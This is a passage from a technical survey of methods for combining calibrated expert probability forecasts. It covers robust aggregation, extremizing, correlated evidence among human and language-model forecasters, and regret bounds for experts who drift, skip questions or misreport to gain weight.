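A bet on the event pays 3 if it happens, and a bet against it pays 1 if it does not, so betting on the event is better when its probability exceeds 25%. Someone who knows that the evidence is independent bets against the event only when the reports are 1/3 and 1/6, and earns 5/3 per round on average. This rule is risky for someone who knows only that the experts are calibrated, because the event might never happen when the reports are 2/3 and 1/6, and the average payoff could then be as low as 1.48.

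The best guarantee is 23/14, or about 1.64. Following expert 2 alone already earns this amount, so calibration does not guarantee any gain from combining the experts in this decision.

### Probability forecasts under Brier loss

The same experts look much more useful together when the task is to state a probability. Consider forecasts that are a sum of separate terms, one for each expert:

p = g_1(p_1) + … + g_N(p_N)

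Since y is 0 or 1, the Brier loss (p − y)² equals y − 2yp + p². The average of p² depends only on the reports. The average of y is the base rate, which equals any calibrated expert's average forecast. The average of y g_i(p_i) equals the average of p_i g_i(p_i), because the event happens in a fraction x of the rounds in which expert i says x. The aggregator can therefore calculate the average loss without seeing outcomes, and choose the terms g_i that minimize it. This amounts to regressing the outcomes on the reports, with calibration replacing the outcome data.

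Every expert's forecast has this form, and so does every linear pool, so the best sum is at least as good as any of them. Replacing any of its values below 0 with 0, and any above 1 with 1, can only reduce the loss. If all the sum's values are between 0 and 1, no other rule has a better worst case. The values then satisfy the calibration equations, so they might be the true frequencies, in which case no rule could improve on them.

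For the four profiles in the table, the best sum gives forecasts of 1/13, 8/13, 4/13 and 11/13, or about 8%, 62%, 31% and 85%. These are close to the true frequencies. The average losses are as follows.

| Forecast | Brier loss |
|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.2222 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1667 |
| Best linear pool | 0.1630 |
| Best sum of separate terms | 0.1538 |
| True frequencies | 0.1536 |

The sum achieves 98% of the possible improvement over expert 2. A better forecast improves the bet's payoff only if it changes the action, and in the one profile where combining the two experts would change it, the probability is close to the 25% threshold. Brier loss also falls with smaller improvements, such as raising expert 2's forecast from 75% to 85% when expert 1 is confident too.

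The calculation also doesn't need the full list of profiles, only how often each pair of experts gives each pair of reports. For five experts who each use eleven values, there are 1,210 such frequencies. However, a sum of separate terms cannot represent every pattern.

### Why the joint frequencies matter

Balsubramani and Freund (2015) had used a similar argument for yes-or-no answers in *Optimally Combining Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*. Suppose three classifiers label three examples and each makes one mistake. If they split two to one on every example, the majority is always right, because each split requires at least one mistake and there are only three in total. If the classifiers always agree, no combination improves on any one of them. The decision-maker can tell the two cases apart from the answers alone. Without seeing how the classifiers' answers line up on each example, the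 decision-maker gets the best guarantee by following the classifier with the best record.

The same conclusion holds for more general evidence. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) prove that, with two states and two actions, no rule has a better guarantee than using the best source alone. In their example, a treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient, and both diseases are equally common. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% and 10%. Nobody has studied how often the symptoms occur together. Treating everyone with a cough yields an average payoff of 8.5, and treating everyone with a fever yields 6.5. Treating everyone with either symptom would yield 8.75 if the symptoms were independent given the disease, but could yield as little as 7.5 if they were not.

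Using more than one source can help when there are more actions to choose from. If a second treatment has the opposite payoffs, using the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment guarantees a payoff of 17, compared with 15 from either symptom alone. But each decision still relies on one source. An aggregator who also knows how often each combination of reports occurs can do better, because those frequencies limit how likely the event can be given each combination.

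*Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case that dates from Gutmann and colleagues (1991). Two calibrated experts each give forecasts spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and neither expert's forecast helps to predict the other's. Each expert alone has a Brier loss of 1/6. The two forecasts together reveal the outcome, because the event happens exactly when they add up to more than 100%.

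This follows from calibration alone. For example, expert 1 forecasts more than 60% in 40% of rounds. These forecasts average 80%, so the event happens in 80% of those rounds, or 32% of all rounds. Expert 2 forecasts less than 40% in 40% of rounds. These forecasts average 20%, so the event happens in 20% of those rounds, or 8% of all rounds. At most 8 of the 32 percentage points can therefore come from rounds where expert 2 forecasts less than 40%, so in at least 24% of all rounds the event happens, expert 1 forecasts above 60% and expert 2 forecasts above 40%. Exactly 24% of rounds have such forecasts, so the event happens in all of them. The same argument with other thresholds covers every pair of forecasts that adds up to more than 100%.

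### Learning without seeing outcomes

An aggregator may never learn the outcomes, or may learn them too late to use. A hospital, for example, may have years of doctors' opinions about a hidden condition but few definitive diagnoses. Guo and colleagues show how to approach the robust max-min benchmark without outcomes, by learning how often each profile occurs. Each round of their method has three steps.

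1. The decision-maker calculates the share of past rounds with each profile.
2. They find the rule with the best worst case for those shares.
3. They see the current profile and take the action that the rule assigns to it.

In a short record, the calibration equations may have no solution. Suppose the first three days of the rain example include two from group A and one from group B. Expert 1 said 1/3 on all three days, which implies one rainy day in total, but expert 2 said 2/3 on the two group A days, which implies 4/3 rainy days in that group alone. The algorithm therefore allows frequencies that violate the equations and adds a penalty to the payoff in proportion to the violation.

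If the profiles are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the regret against the benchmark is of order √(mT), where m is the number of possible profiles and T is the number of rounds. With five experts and eleven possible forecast values, the explicit bound exceeds the greatest possible regret for at least the first 644,000 rounds. If the experts' calibration error does not shrink as T grows, there is also a constant regret per round.

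The fixed distribution is necessary because later profiles can change the meaning of earlier ones. In an example by Guo and colleagues, both experts say 50% for the first third of the period, and the rest can go in two ways.

| | Second third | Last third | Event in the first third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation 1 | 50% and 0% | 0% and 50% | always |
| Continuation 2 | 50% and 100% | 100% and 50% | never |

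In continuation 1, expert 1 says 50% throughout the first two thirds, so the event must happen in half of those rounds. Expert 2's reports of 0% mean it never happens in the second third, so it must happen in every round of the first third. By the same reasoning, in continuation 2 it must happen in no round of the first third. During the first third, the decision-maker cannot tell which continuation will follow, so any method makes at least T/6 more wrong decisions than the benchmark in one of them.

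Nobody can confirm that experts are calibrated without seeing some outcomes, which is a problem for learning without them. Balsubramani and Freund address a similar problem by using a small set of labelled examples to estimate each classifier's accuracy and a much larger unlabelled set to study how the classifiers' answers combine. The same approach could be used here, since checking five experts separately involves only 55 frequencies, but the experts must remain calibrated after the labelled examples run out.

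The reports alone can sometimes show that the experts are not all calibrated. Suppose that two experts each say 90% in half of the rounds and 10% in the other half. If both are calibrated, then in 45% of all rounds expert 1 says 90% and the event occurs. In only 5% of all rounds, expert 2 says 10% and the event occurs, so both experts must say 90% in at least 40% of rounds. The same argument, applied to rounds where the event does not occur, shows that both must say 10% in at least 40%. If they agree in fewer than 80% of rounds, at least one of them is miscalibrated.

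For two experts, Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera found a complete set of inequalities of this kind. For larger groups, checking every pair is not enough. Arieli and colleagues give an example in which three experts independently say 3/14, 1/2 or 11/14, each value equally often. Any two of them could be calibrated together, but not all three. Passing every such test does not prove calibration, because two experts who always say 30% pass whether the event happens 30% of the time or 80%.

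### One learner for each profile

An aggregator who sees outcomes no longer has to assume that the experts are calibrated or that the profiles come from a fixed distribution. It can run a separate copy of Hedge for each forecast profile, with the available actions as the "experts". Each copy learns only from the rounds with its own profile. The benchmark is now the best assignment of actions to profiles in hindsight, and with d actions and payoffs between −U and U, Guo and colleagues bound the regret by

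2U √(2mT ln d)

Over 2,700 days of the rain example, the three copies of Hedge make the wrong decision about whether to prepare for rain at most about 706 times on average. Someone who follows either expert makes 900 wrong decisions, and the best rule that uses both reports makes 600.

This method becomes impractical as experts are added. Five experts give 161,051 profiles, and the bound on excess mistakes then takes about 22 million rounds to fall below one per ten rounds. Under Brier loss, Foster and Hart's method of keeping a running average for each profile has the same problem. For about the first 2.4 million rounds, the excess loss it allows is larger than the entire loss from always forecasting 50%.

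The bounds assume that all profiles matter, but real experts often agree and may regularly produce only a few hundred. Even then, each copy learns from scratch, without using data from similar profiles. Calibration connects the profiles, because a high frequency in one requires lower frequencies in others that share a report with it. Guo and colleagues leave open whether an aggregator who sees outcomes could use these connections to learn faster.

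### A combined forecaster who is always calibrated

The rules above protect the aggregator's payoff or loss, but the combined forecasts need not be calibrated. In the four-profile example, the best sum forecasts 31% when the experts say 2/3 and 1/6, although the experts' calibration allows the true frequency to be anything from 0% to 43%. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) requires the combined forecaster to be calibrated in every environment consistent with what the aggregator knows. People can then use the combined forecasts for any decision, or combine them with other calibrated forecasts.

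In this model, each case falls into one of a finite set of observable states, such as a patient's combination of age and symptoms. The aggregator knows how common each state is and how often each expert gives each report in that state. Only the probability of the event in each state is unknown. This assumption suits a hospital that can match doctors' opinions to patient records, but not someone who sees three weather forecasts and knows nothing about the data behind them.

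In one of Tang and Zhang's examples, there are three equally common states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 says | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Expert 2 says | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Combined forecast | 10% | 50% | 70% |

Expert 2 reveals the probability in state 1, and expert 1 reveals it in state 3. The probabilities in states 1 and 2 must average 30%, so the probability in state 2 is 50%.

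When the equations do not determine every state's probability, the aggregator has to group states. A group is usable only if adding and subtracting the experts' calibration equations determines how often the event happens in it. Otherwise, two environments would fit everything the aggregator knows but give the group different frequencies, and any single forecast for the group would be miscalibrated in at least one of them. A randomized forecaster can also include a state in a group with some probability, for example by forecasting 30% for half of the patients in that state and 60% for the rest. Tang and Zhang call a forecaster made from usable groups "constructible".

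This requirement can increase Brier loss. If the states in the four-profile example are the profiles themselves, an aggregator limited to the usable groups can do no better than follow one of the two experts, perhaps choosing between them at random. The lowest Brier loss of any constructible forecaster is then expert 2's 0.1667, compared with 0.1538 for the best sum of separate terms. An aggregator who cares only about Brier loss has no reason to impose the requirement.

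Tang and Zhang compare constructible forecasters by how useful they are for decisions. One forecaster is at least as informative as another if people who act on its forecasts do at least as well in every decision problem. With randomized forecasts, an efficient algorithm finds a constructible forecaster that is at least as informative as a chosen expert, and no other constructible forecaster is more informative than the one it finds. For a given proper loss that satisfies mild conditions, a second efficient algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest loss that such a forecaster can have.

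If the forecaster must always give the same forecast in the same state, both problems become NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves them in general unless P = NP. This is true even with two experts, one of whom always reports the base rate. The forecaster must then put each state entirely inside or outside a group, and finding a usable group can be as hard as deciding whether some numbers in a given list add up exactly to a target. A hospital with many patient types may therefore have to randomize its forecasts, sometimes giving different ones to two patients with identical records.

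## How correlation among experts changes the right rule

If two experts each report 70% and the prior is 1/2, the combined forecast should be 70% if they have the same evidence and 84.5% if their evidence is conditionally independent. Mistaking either case for the other raises the expected Brier loss by 0.021, and the aggregator can't tell from the two reports which case applies.

A record of earlier reports helps the aggregator, even without outcomes. Suppose both experts are calibrated and each says 70% in half of the rounds and 30% in the other half. Experts with the same evidence agree in every round, while those with conditionally independent evidence agree in 58% of rounds. But an agreement rate of 58% doesn't prove conditional independence. At that rate, calibration allows the event to happen in anywhere from 69% to 100% of the rounds in which both experts say 70%, so the aggregator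 still needs outcomes or an assumption about the evidence.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

In the rain example, averaging two calibrated experts produced an uncalibrated forecast. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, and later Ranjan and Gneiting, proved that a linear pool of calibrated experts is always uncalibrated if the weights are positive and the experts sometimes disagree. For yes-or-no events, a short proof compares two quantities. Let μ be the base rate, V_i the variance of expert i's forecasts, and p the linear pool.

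1. If expert i is calibrated, the average of p_i y equals the average of p_i². The covariance between the expert's forecasts and the outcomes is therefore V_i.
2. The pool is a weighted average of the forecasts, so its covariance with the outcomes is w_1 V_1 + … + w_N V_N.
3. The pool's own variance is smaller than this sum. The difference, D, is the weighted average squared distance between the experts' forecasts and the pool, which is positive if the experts ever disagree.
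4. If the pool were calibrated, its variance would equal its covariance with the outcomes, by the first step. It does not, so the pool is uncalibrated.

The proof also gives the direction of the error. The slope of the straight line that best predicts outcomes from the pool is

1 + D/(variance of the pool)

which is greater than one. On average, the event's frequency therefore moves further from the base rate than the pool does.

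In the rain example, D is 1/54 and the equal-weight pool's variance is 1/162, so the slope is 4. Moving the pool's forecasts of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 four times as far from the base rate of 4/9 gives 2/3, 0 and 2/3, which are the frequencies of rain. An extremizing rule that moves forecasts away from one half would leave the two forecasts of 1/2 unchanged.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extend the theorem to forecasts of any numerical quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. For these forecasts, averaging calibrated distributions produces one that is too wide. They add that real forecasters are often overconfident, so the widening can correct for their overconfidence, which helps explain why linear pools do well in practice.

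One remedy is to transform the average. The beta-transformed linear pool, which *Forecast combinations* (2022) credits to Ranjan and Gneiting, applies the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution to the average. If both parameters are 1, the average stays the same, and if both are 2, an average of 70% becomes 78.4%. The aggregator can fit the parameters and the experts' weights together by maximum likelihood on past outcomes, and unequal parameters allow for a base rate other than one half.

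### Two reasons to extremize

Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). Peng, Luo and colleagues summarize them in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) as compression of the probability scale and the pooling of partly independent information.

Compression occurs because a forecast cannot go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose the right forecast is 95%, and two experts make equal and opposite errors of 1.5 in log odds. They report 80.9% and 98.8%, which average to 89.9%. The average is too low because a forecast of 95% has much more room to fall than to rise. Averaging the log odds would give 95%, so this reason for extremizing applies to the linear pool but largely disappears with the logarithmic pool.

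When experts have partly independent information, each one's forecast stays closer to the base rate than the group's evidence warrants, because each lacks what the others know. This affects both pools, and a common correction is to multiply the log odds of the combined forecast by a factor. With a prior of 1/2 and two experts who agree, the right factor is 1 if they have the same evidence and 2 if their evidence is conditionally independent given the outcome.

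### How much overlap matters

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model the cases in between in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. They treat all relevant information as many tiny pieces, positive if they favor the event and negative if they count against it. The event happens if the total is positive, which has a prior probability of 1/2. Each expert sees the sum of a subset of the pieces and reports the probability of the event given that sum. The sums follow a joint normal distribution, and two experts' sums are correlated to the extent that their subsets overlap.

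In the simplest version, each of N experts sees a fraction δ of all the information and shares a fraction λ of it with each other expert. Let z_i be the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p_i, so that a report of 50% has z_i = 0 and a report of 70% has z_i = 0.524. The best forecast given the reports then has

z = K √((1 − δ)/(1 − Kδ)) × (average of the z_i), where K = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ)

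K is the effective number of separate experts. It equals the number of experts, N, if they share no information and 1 if they share all of it. The table shows the best forecast when each expert says 70% and sees a tenth of the information.

| Share of evidence in common | Two experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.7% | 99.98% |
| 25% | 80.7% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 76.2% | 81.8% |
| 75% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
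| 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

With five experts, an overlap of only a quarter lowers the forecast from near certainty to 92.5%. The top entry for two experts is 86.7% rather than 84.5% because separate pieces of information in this model are independent only before the outcome is fixed.

Satopää and his co-authors prove that the fully informed forecast is more likely than not to be more extreme than the forecast from averaging the z_i, unless all experts use the same information. They suggest extremizing more when a group is large, expert and diverse, and less when its members collaborate, share resources or face a hard problem.

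### When extremizing makes a forecast worse

"More likely than not" leaves many exceptions. The clearest is a group whose members share nearly all their evidence. If ten analysts have read the same report and agree, their agreement is no reason to make the combined forecast more extreme than their individual ones.

Overconfident experts are another exception, even when their evidence is independent. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and two experts always forecast either 90% or 10%, but each is right only 70% of the time. When both say 90%, the event happens 84.5% of the time. Their average of 90% is already too extreme, and moving it further from one half would raise the expected loss.

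Extremizing can also move the forecast in the wrong direction if the aggregator misjudges the prior. If the prior is 90%, two conditionally independent reports of 70% are evidence against the event, so pushing 70% towards 100% increases the error. An aggregator can avoid some of these mistakes by fitting the extremizing factor to past outcomes and allowing it to fall below one.

### Adding nine copies of an expert

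The rules respond differently when experts share evidence. Suppose expert A says 70%, expert B says 40%, and the prior is 1/2. Adding nine more experts who always repeat A's forecast doesn't change the evidence, but two of the rules now give very different forecasts.

| Rule | A and B | A, B and nine copies of A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 55.0% | 67.3% |
| Sum of log odds | 60.9% | 99.97% |

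The copies move the average most of the way to A's forecast, but no number of copies can move it past that forecast. The sum of log odds has no such limit, because it treats the copies as ten separate pieces of evidence. If A's and B's evidence is conditionally independent, the right forecast is 60.9%, with an expected log loss of 0.669. The sum's forecast of 99.97% has an expected log loss of 3.16, which is worse than the 0.693 from always forecasting 50%. Neyman describes the same danger with medical tests, where treating related false positives as independent makes a patient's estimated risk too high.

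Exponential weights also start at 67.3% under log loss, because A's ten entries begin with ten elevenths of the weight. The effect then fades if A is the worse forecaster. All ten entries have the same losses, so the ratio of their combined weight to B's starts at ten to one but changes exactly as it would if A were entered once. If B's log loss is lower by 0.05 a round, B's weight equals their combined weight after about 46 rounds. The bound on total regret against B rises from ln 2, or 0.69, to ln 11, or 2.40, regardless of the number of rounds. Against A, the bound falls to ln(11/10), or 0.10.

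A rule that learns a separate weight for each expert's log odds can also handle copies, by giving each of A's ten entries a tenth of the weight A would have alone. It has to learn these weights from outcomes, whereas the weights in a fixed sum of log odds never change.

### Regret bounds that count the share of good experts

The bound of ln(11/10) is an example of a quantile regret bound, which depends on the fraction of experts who do well instead of on their number. The proof changes one line of the earlier argument for mixable losses. There, the aggregator's total loss was at most −(1/η) ln W, where W is the average over experts of e^(−η × total loss), and keeping a single expert's term gave the bound (ln N)/η. Suppose instead that k of the N experts each have a total loss of at most L. Keeping all k terms gives W ≥ (k/N) e^(−ηL), and therefore

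aggregator's total loss ≤ L + (1/η) ln(N/k)

If a fraction ε of the experts each have a total loss of at most L, the aggregator's total loss exceeds L by at most ln(1/ε)/η. For example, if 100 of 1,000 experts are good, the aggregator's total log loss (for which η = 1) exceeds that of the worst of those 100 by at most 2.3. The corresponding bound for the single best expert is 6.9. The inequality holds for every ε at once, so the rule can be used without knowing how many experts are good.

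For losses that are not mixable, the best learning rate η depends on ε. An aggregator who knew ε could set η = √(8 ln(1/ε)/T) and have regret of at most √(T ln(1/ε)/2). In 2009, Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu introduced NormalHedge, which achieves regret of this order in long records without being given ε.

Quantile bounds reduce the extra regret from a large pool if the additional experts are as good as the original ones. They help less when many bad experts are added, because the fraction of good experts shrinks, although the regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number added. Under log loss, adding a million copies of a bad expert raises the bound on regret relative to one good expert to 13.8.

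These quantile bounds are the same whether the 100 good experts are copies of one another or have 100 separate sources of evidence. With separate sources, a rule that combined the experts' evidence could do far better than any one of them, but the bounds don't reflect that improvement.

### Correlated reports, correlated errors and correlated evidence

Papers on forecasting often call experts "correlated" without specifying what is correlated. It may be the experts' reports p_i, their errors p_i − y, or their evidence given the outcome. These measures can point in opposite directions. In the next table, the experts with independent evidence have a prior of 1/2 and are calibrated. Those who are right 70% of the time say 70% or 30%, and those who are right 90% of the time say 90% or 10%.

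| Two experts | Reports | Errors | Reports once the outcome is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of each other | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent evidence, each right 70% of the time | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, each right 90% of the time | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| The rain example | −0.50 | 0.83 | −1 on rainy days, −0.25 on dry days |

Weak experts' errors are highly correlated because each error is the difference between a forecast and the same outcome. When the event happens, every forecast below 100% was too low. As experts improve, their errors become less correlated and their forecasts become more correlated, because the forecasts follow the truth more closely.

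The correlation between experts' errors determines how much averaging helps. If two experts have the same average Brier loss v, and their errors average zero and have correlation r, the equal-weight average of their forecasts has a loss of v(1 + r)/2. In the rain example, this gives 0.222 × 1.83/2 = 0.204, as before.

But correlated errors do not limit what other rules can achieve. Take a very large crowd of the experts who are right 70% of the time. Their average forecast is 58% when the event is going to happen and 42% when it is not, so its Brier loss is 0.176, and adding experts cannot lower it. An aggregator who extremizes 58% to 100% and 42% to 0% has a loss of zero. That rule's performance depends on how much dependence remains among the forecasts once the outcome is fixed, and here there is none.

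### Dependence among human forecasters

*Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* avoids the shared-outcome problem by measuring errors against the probabilities implied by betting odds. Judges forecast 48 matches, some analytically and others intuitively. The table gives the average distance from those implied probabilities in percentage points.

| Judges averaged | Analytical | Intuitive | Both kinds |
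|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.95 | 18.90 | 19.93 |
| 2 | 18.48 | 16.78 | 13.90 |
| 5 | 16.83 | 15.23 | 12.11 |
| 10 | 16.24 | 14.66 | 11.13 |

Two judges who used different approaches did better than ten who used the same one. If the deviations are roughly normal, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.56 between judges who used the same approach and about zero between those who used different ones. All the judges forecast the same matches, so how people reach a judgment can matter as much as the number of people.

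### Dependence among language models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Some questions had been resolved before the models' training ended, but the mean was still 0.78 after removing those where the models probably knew the answer. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, from work by Mannes and colleagues, and concludes that the three models amount to one forecaster with some noise.

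This conclusion goes further than the figures support. Spiro's errors are p − y, so part of their correlation comes from the shared outcome, y. In the table above, experts with independent evidence have a higher error correlation, 0.84, if each is right 70% of the time. They would need to be right about 92% of the time for the correlation to fall to 0.3, so the human range probably comes from a different kind of measurement.

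The published figures also imply that averaging the models would have helped. Their individual Brier losses were 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. Given these losses and the models' correlations and biases (average errors), their equal-weight average would have had a loss of 0.150, lower than the best single model's 0.161. Adding more models of the same kind would have helped little, because the average of any number of models with the same correlations and biases could not have a loss below about 0.137. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a loss of 0.084.

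*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar floor for language models that answer questions. If the models' errors were independent, the best team of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When models tend to get the same questions wrong, the most accurate ones may not form the best team, and beyond some point adding more models cannot remove the remaining uncertainty.

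Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, asked which models to combine when an aggregator is limited to five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting. Each model gave three forecasts per question. Aitchison and colleagues scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from each. For each division, they averaged the forecasts and kept the result between 5% and 95%.

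The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third by itself, but excluding it lowered the score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding the specially trained model lowered the score by 0.6 points, and excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other.

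Aitchison and colleagues attribute Grok 4's value to its low correlation with the other models. They measured the distance between the models' reports with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two probabilities are equal. This is a sensible measure for averaging because, for a given level of individual accuracy, the average's Brier loss falls as the reports spread out. However, the divergence does not show whether the models had different evidence.

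The sample is also small for comparing teams. A 1.7-point difference is about 0.012 in log loss per question, or 1.3 over all 113 questions. Raising the probability of the actual outcome from 10% to 38% on a single question would lower the total log loss by as much. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the teams on the same questions and give no confidence intervals. They consider the ranking of the contributions robust and their sizes indicative, but a few questions could change the ranking too.

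Using different models and giving them different evidence are separate ways to reduce dependence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improves forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of identical ones. It also reports that giving each model its own part of the evidence prevents the models from simply following one another. The survey recommends that evaluations report both the diversity of the models and the overlap in their evidence.

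### Dependence between people and models

People may add something to a team of models that another model would not. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* studied predictions of neuroscience results and found that language models agreed more with one another than with human experts. The models were more accurate than the experts, yet adding a person to any team formed from the three Llama 2 models tested improved the team's accuracy when the combining rule used each member's confidence. When the rule ignored confidence, adding a person did not always help.

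More accurate models may have less to gain from human forecasts. Peng and colleagues report that Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber (2026) found what they call the accuracy-correlation effect, in which the more accurate a language model's forecasts are, the more they tend to correlate with the combined forecasts of human crowds. The better models need not be copying people or using the same sources. In the table of correlations, the report correlation for experts with independent evidence rises from 0.16 to 0.64 simply because the experts become more accurate.

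Language models could also influence human forecasters. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved somewhat towards what the language models later predicted, with a correlation of 0.20. After allowing for both moving towards the truth, the remaining estimated influence was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it leaves open whether human forecasters have become less independent of the models.

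## Experts who drift, skip questions or misreport

Even when an aggregator understands how the experts' evidence is related, the experts may violate the theorems' assumptions. They may become less accurate, skip questions, forecast events that take months to resolve, or misreport their beliefs to win a prize. The best-expert guarantee holds for any reports, so most methods for handling these problems build on it, with a larger regret bound.

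### When the best expert changes

Suppose that for 500 rounds expert A says 80% or 20% and is right 80% of the time, while expert B always says 50%. They then swap roles for another 500 rounds. Each expert has a total Brier loss of 80 in the informed half and 125 in the other, or 205 overall. The Aggregating Algorithm also loses about 205, because by the halfway point A has about e^90 times B's weight, and B needs the whole second half to catch up. Someone who switched from A to B at the halfway point would have lost only 160.

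Fixed Share, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998, adds one step to exponential weights. After each update, the aggregator takes a fraction α of each expert's weight and divides it equally among the other experts. With α = 0.001, expert B's weight never falls below 0.1%, so B needs only a few dozen rounds to overtake expert A.

The regret bound comes from treating every possible schedule of experts as an expert. A schedule with k switches gets the starting weight

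(1/N) × (α/(N − 1))^k × (1 − α)^(T − 1 − k)

Fixed Share gives the same forecasts as the Aggregating Algorithm would if it ran on all these schedules, but it stores only N weights. The regret against a schedule is therefore at most −1/η times the logarithm of its starting weight. With α = k/(T − 1), this gives

regret ≤ (ln N + k ln(N − 1) + k ln(T/k) + k)/η

In the example, the bound is 4.3, so Fixed Share's total loss is at most 164.3. With ten experts, 1,000 rounds and a benchmark that switches three times, the bound is 14.7, compared with 1.15 if the benchmark never switches. An aggregator who does not know the number of switches, k, can set α = 1/t just before round t, which raises the bound from 14.7 to 18.3.

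Fixed Share's guarantee is useful only if switches are rare. With 100 switches in 1,000 rounds, the bound exceeds 250, which is the loss from always forecasting 50%.

### Experts who answer only some questions

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) reports that 15,702 people took part in FiveThirtyEight's 2018–2019 football-forecasting contest, but only 302 of them forecast all 267 games. Comparing participants by their average loss would favour those who chose easy games.

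The standard way to handle experts who skip questions, known as sleeping or specialist experts, is to treat an absent expert as if they had agreed with the aggregator. If Carla skips the first round of the earlier example, Ana's 90% and Ben's 60% combine to 75%. The event happens, so under log loss the aggregator multiplies Ana's weight by 0.9, Ben's by 0.6 and Carla's by 0.75. After rescaling, the weights are 0.400, 0.267 and 0.333, which leaves Carla's unchanged.

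V'yugin and Trunov extend the method to experts who take part with a confidence c_i,t between 0 and 1. The aggregator combines the reports with weights proportional to c_i,t w_i,t, and then multiplies expert i's weight by

e^(−η(c_i,t × expert's loss + (1 − c_i,t) × aggregator's loss))

In rounds with zero confidence, the expert's assumed loss equals the aggregator's and the two cancel in the regret. The usual proof therefore gives

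sum over t of c_i,t × (aggregator's loss − expert i's loss) ≤ (ln N)/η

V'yugin and Trunov apply this to models of electricity demand that specialize in particular seasons or times of day. A model's confidence is 1 within its own period and falls gradually to 0 outside it.

With 20 experts and Brier loss, the aggregator's total loss is at most 1.50 more than any expert's on the questions that expert answered. This is a strong guarantee for an expert who answers 500 questions, but for one who answers five it allows an excess of 0.30 per question, which is more than the loss from saying 50%.

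### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose the aggregator has to make d more forecasts before it learns an outcome. Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) analysed a simple solution, which is to run d + 1 copies of the algorithm in rotation. Each copy learns the outcome of its last forecast before its next turn, so the total regret under a mixable loss is at most

(d + 1)(ln N)/η

With ten experts, Brier loss and daily questions that resolve after 90 days, the delay raises the bound from 1.15 to 105. For bounded convex losses, a delay of d rounds multiplies the bound by only √(d + 1), because each copy of the algorithm runs for fewer rounds.

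No method avoids this extra loss in the worst case. An adversary can repeat the same reports and the same outcome for d + 1 rounds, so the aggregator learns nothing about that outcome until the block is over, and every mistake counts d + 1 times. Real questions are seldom so repetitive, and rotation wastes data because each copy ignores most of the record. An aggregator can instead keep one set of weights and update it whenever an outcome arrives. With a lower learning rate, this method has a guarantee of the same order for bounded losses.

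The bound depends on how many questions are open at once, and hardly at all on how long each takes to resolve. If the aggregator makes one forecast a month and each resolves after three months, four copies are enough and the bound is 4.6.

### How weights and prizes reward exaggeration

Forecasters often care about more than accuracy. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, point out that FiveThirtyEight's published ratings of pollsters can affect the pollsters' future business. They also cite the "wet bias" of some weather forecasters, who report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike being surprised by rain.

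Brier loss is proper, but an expert who wants influence can sometimes gain a larger share of the weight by misreporting. Suppose ten experts start with equal weights and the aggregator uses exponential weights with η = 2. Nine experts forecast 0%, and the tenth believes the chance is 50%. The table shows the tenth expert's weight after the round.

| Report | If the event happens | If it does not | Expected weight |
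|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.2% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| 70% | 40.7% | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| 93% | 44.8% | 1.9% | 23.4% |
| 100% | 45.1% | 1.5% | 23.3% |

The best report is about 93%. If the event happens, the other nine experts lose most of their weight, so the tenth gains a lot from a confident report. If it does not happen, the nine keep their weight and the tenth has little to lose. With a learning rate of 0.1, the best report would be only about 52%. Freeman and colleagues give a similar example for a closely related update rule.

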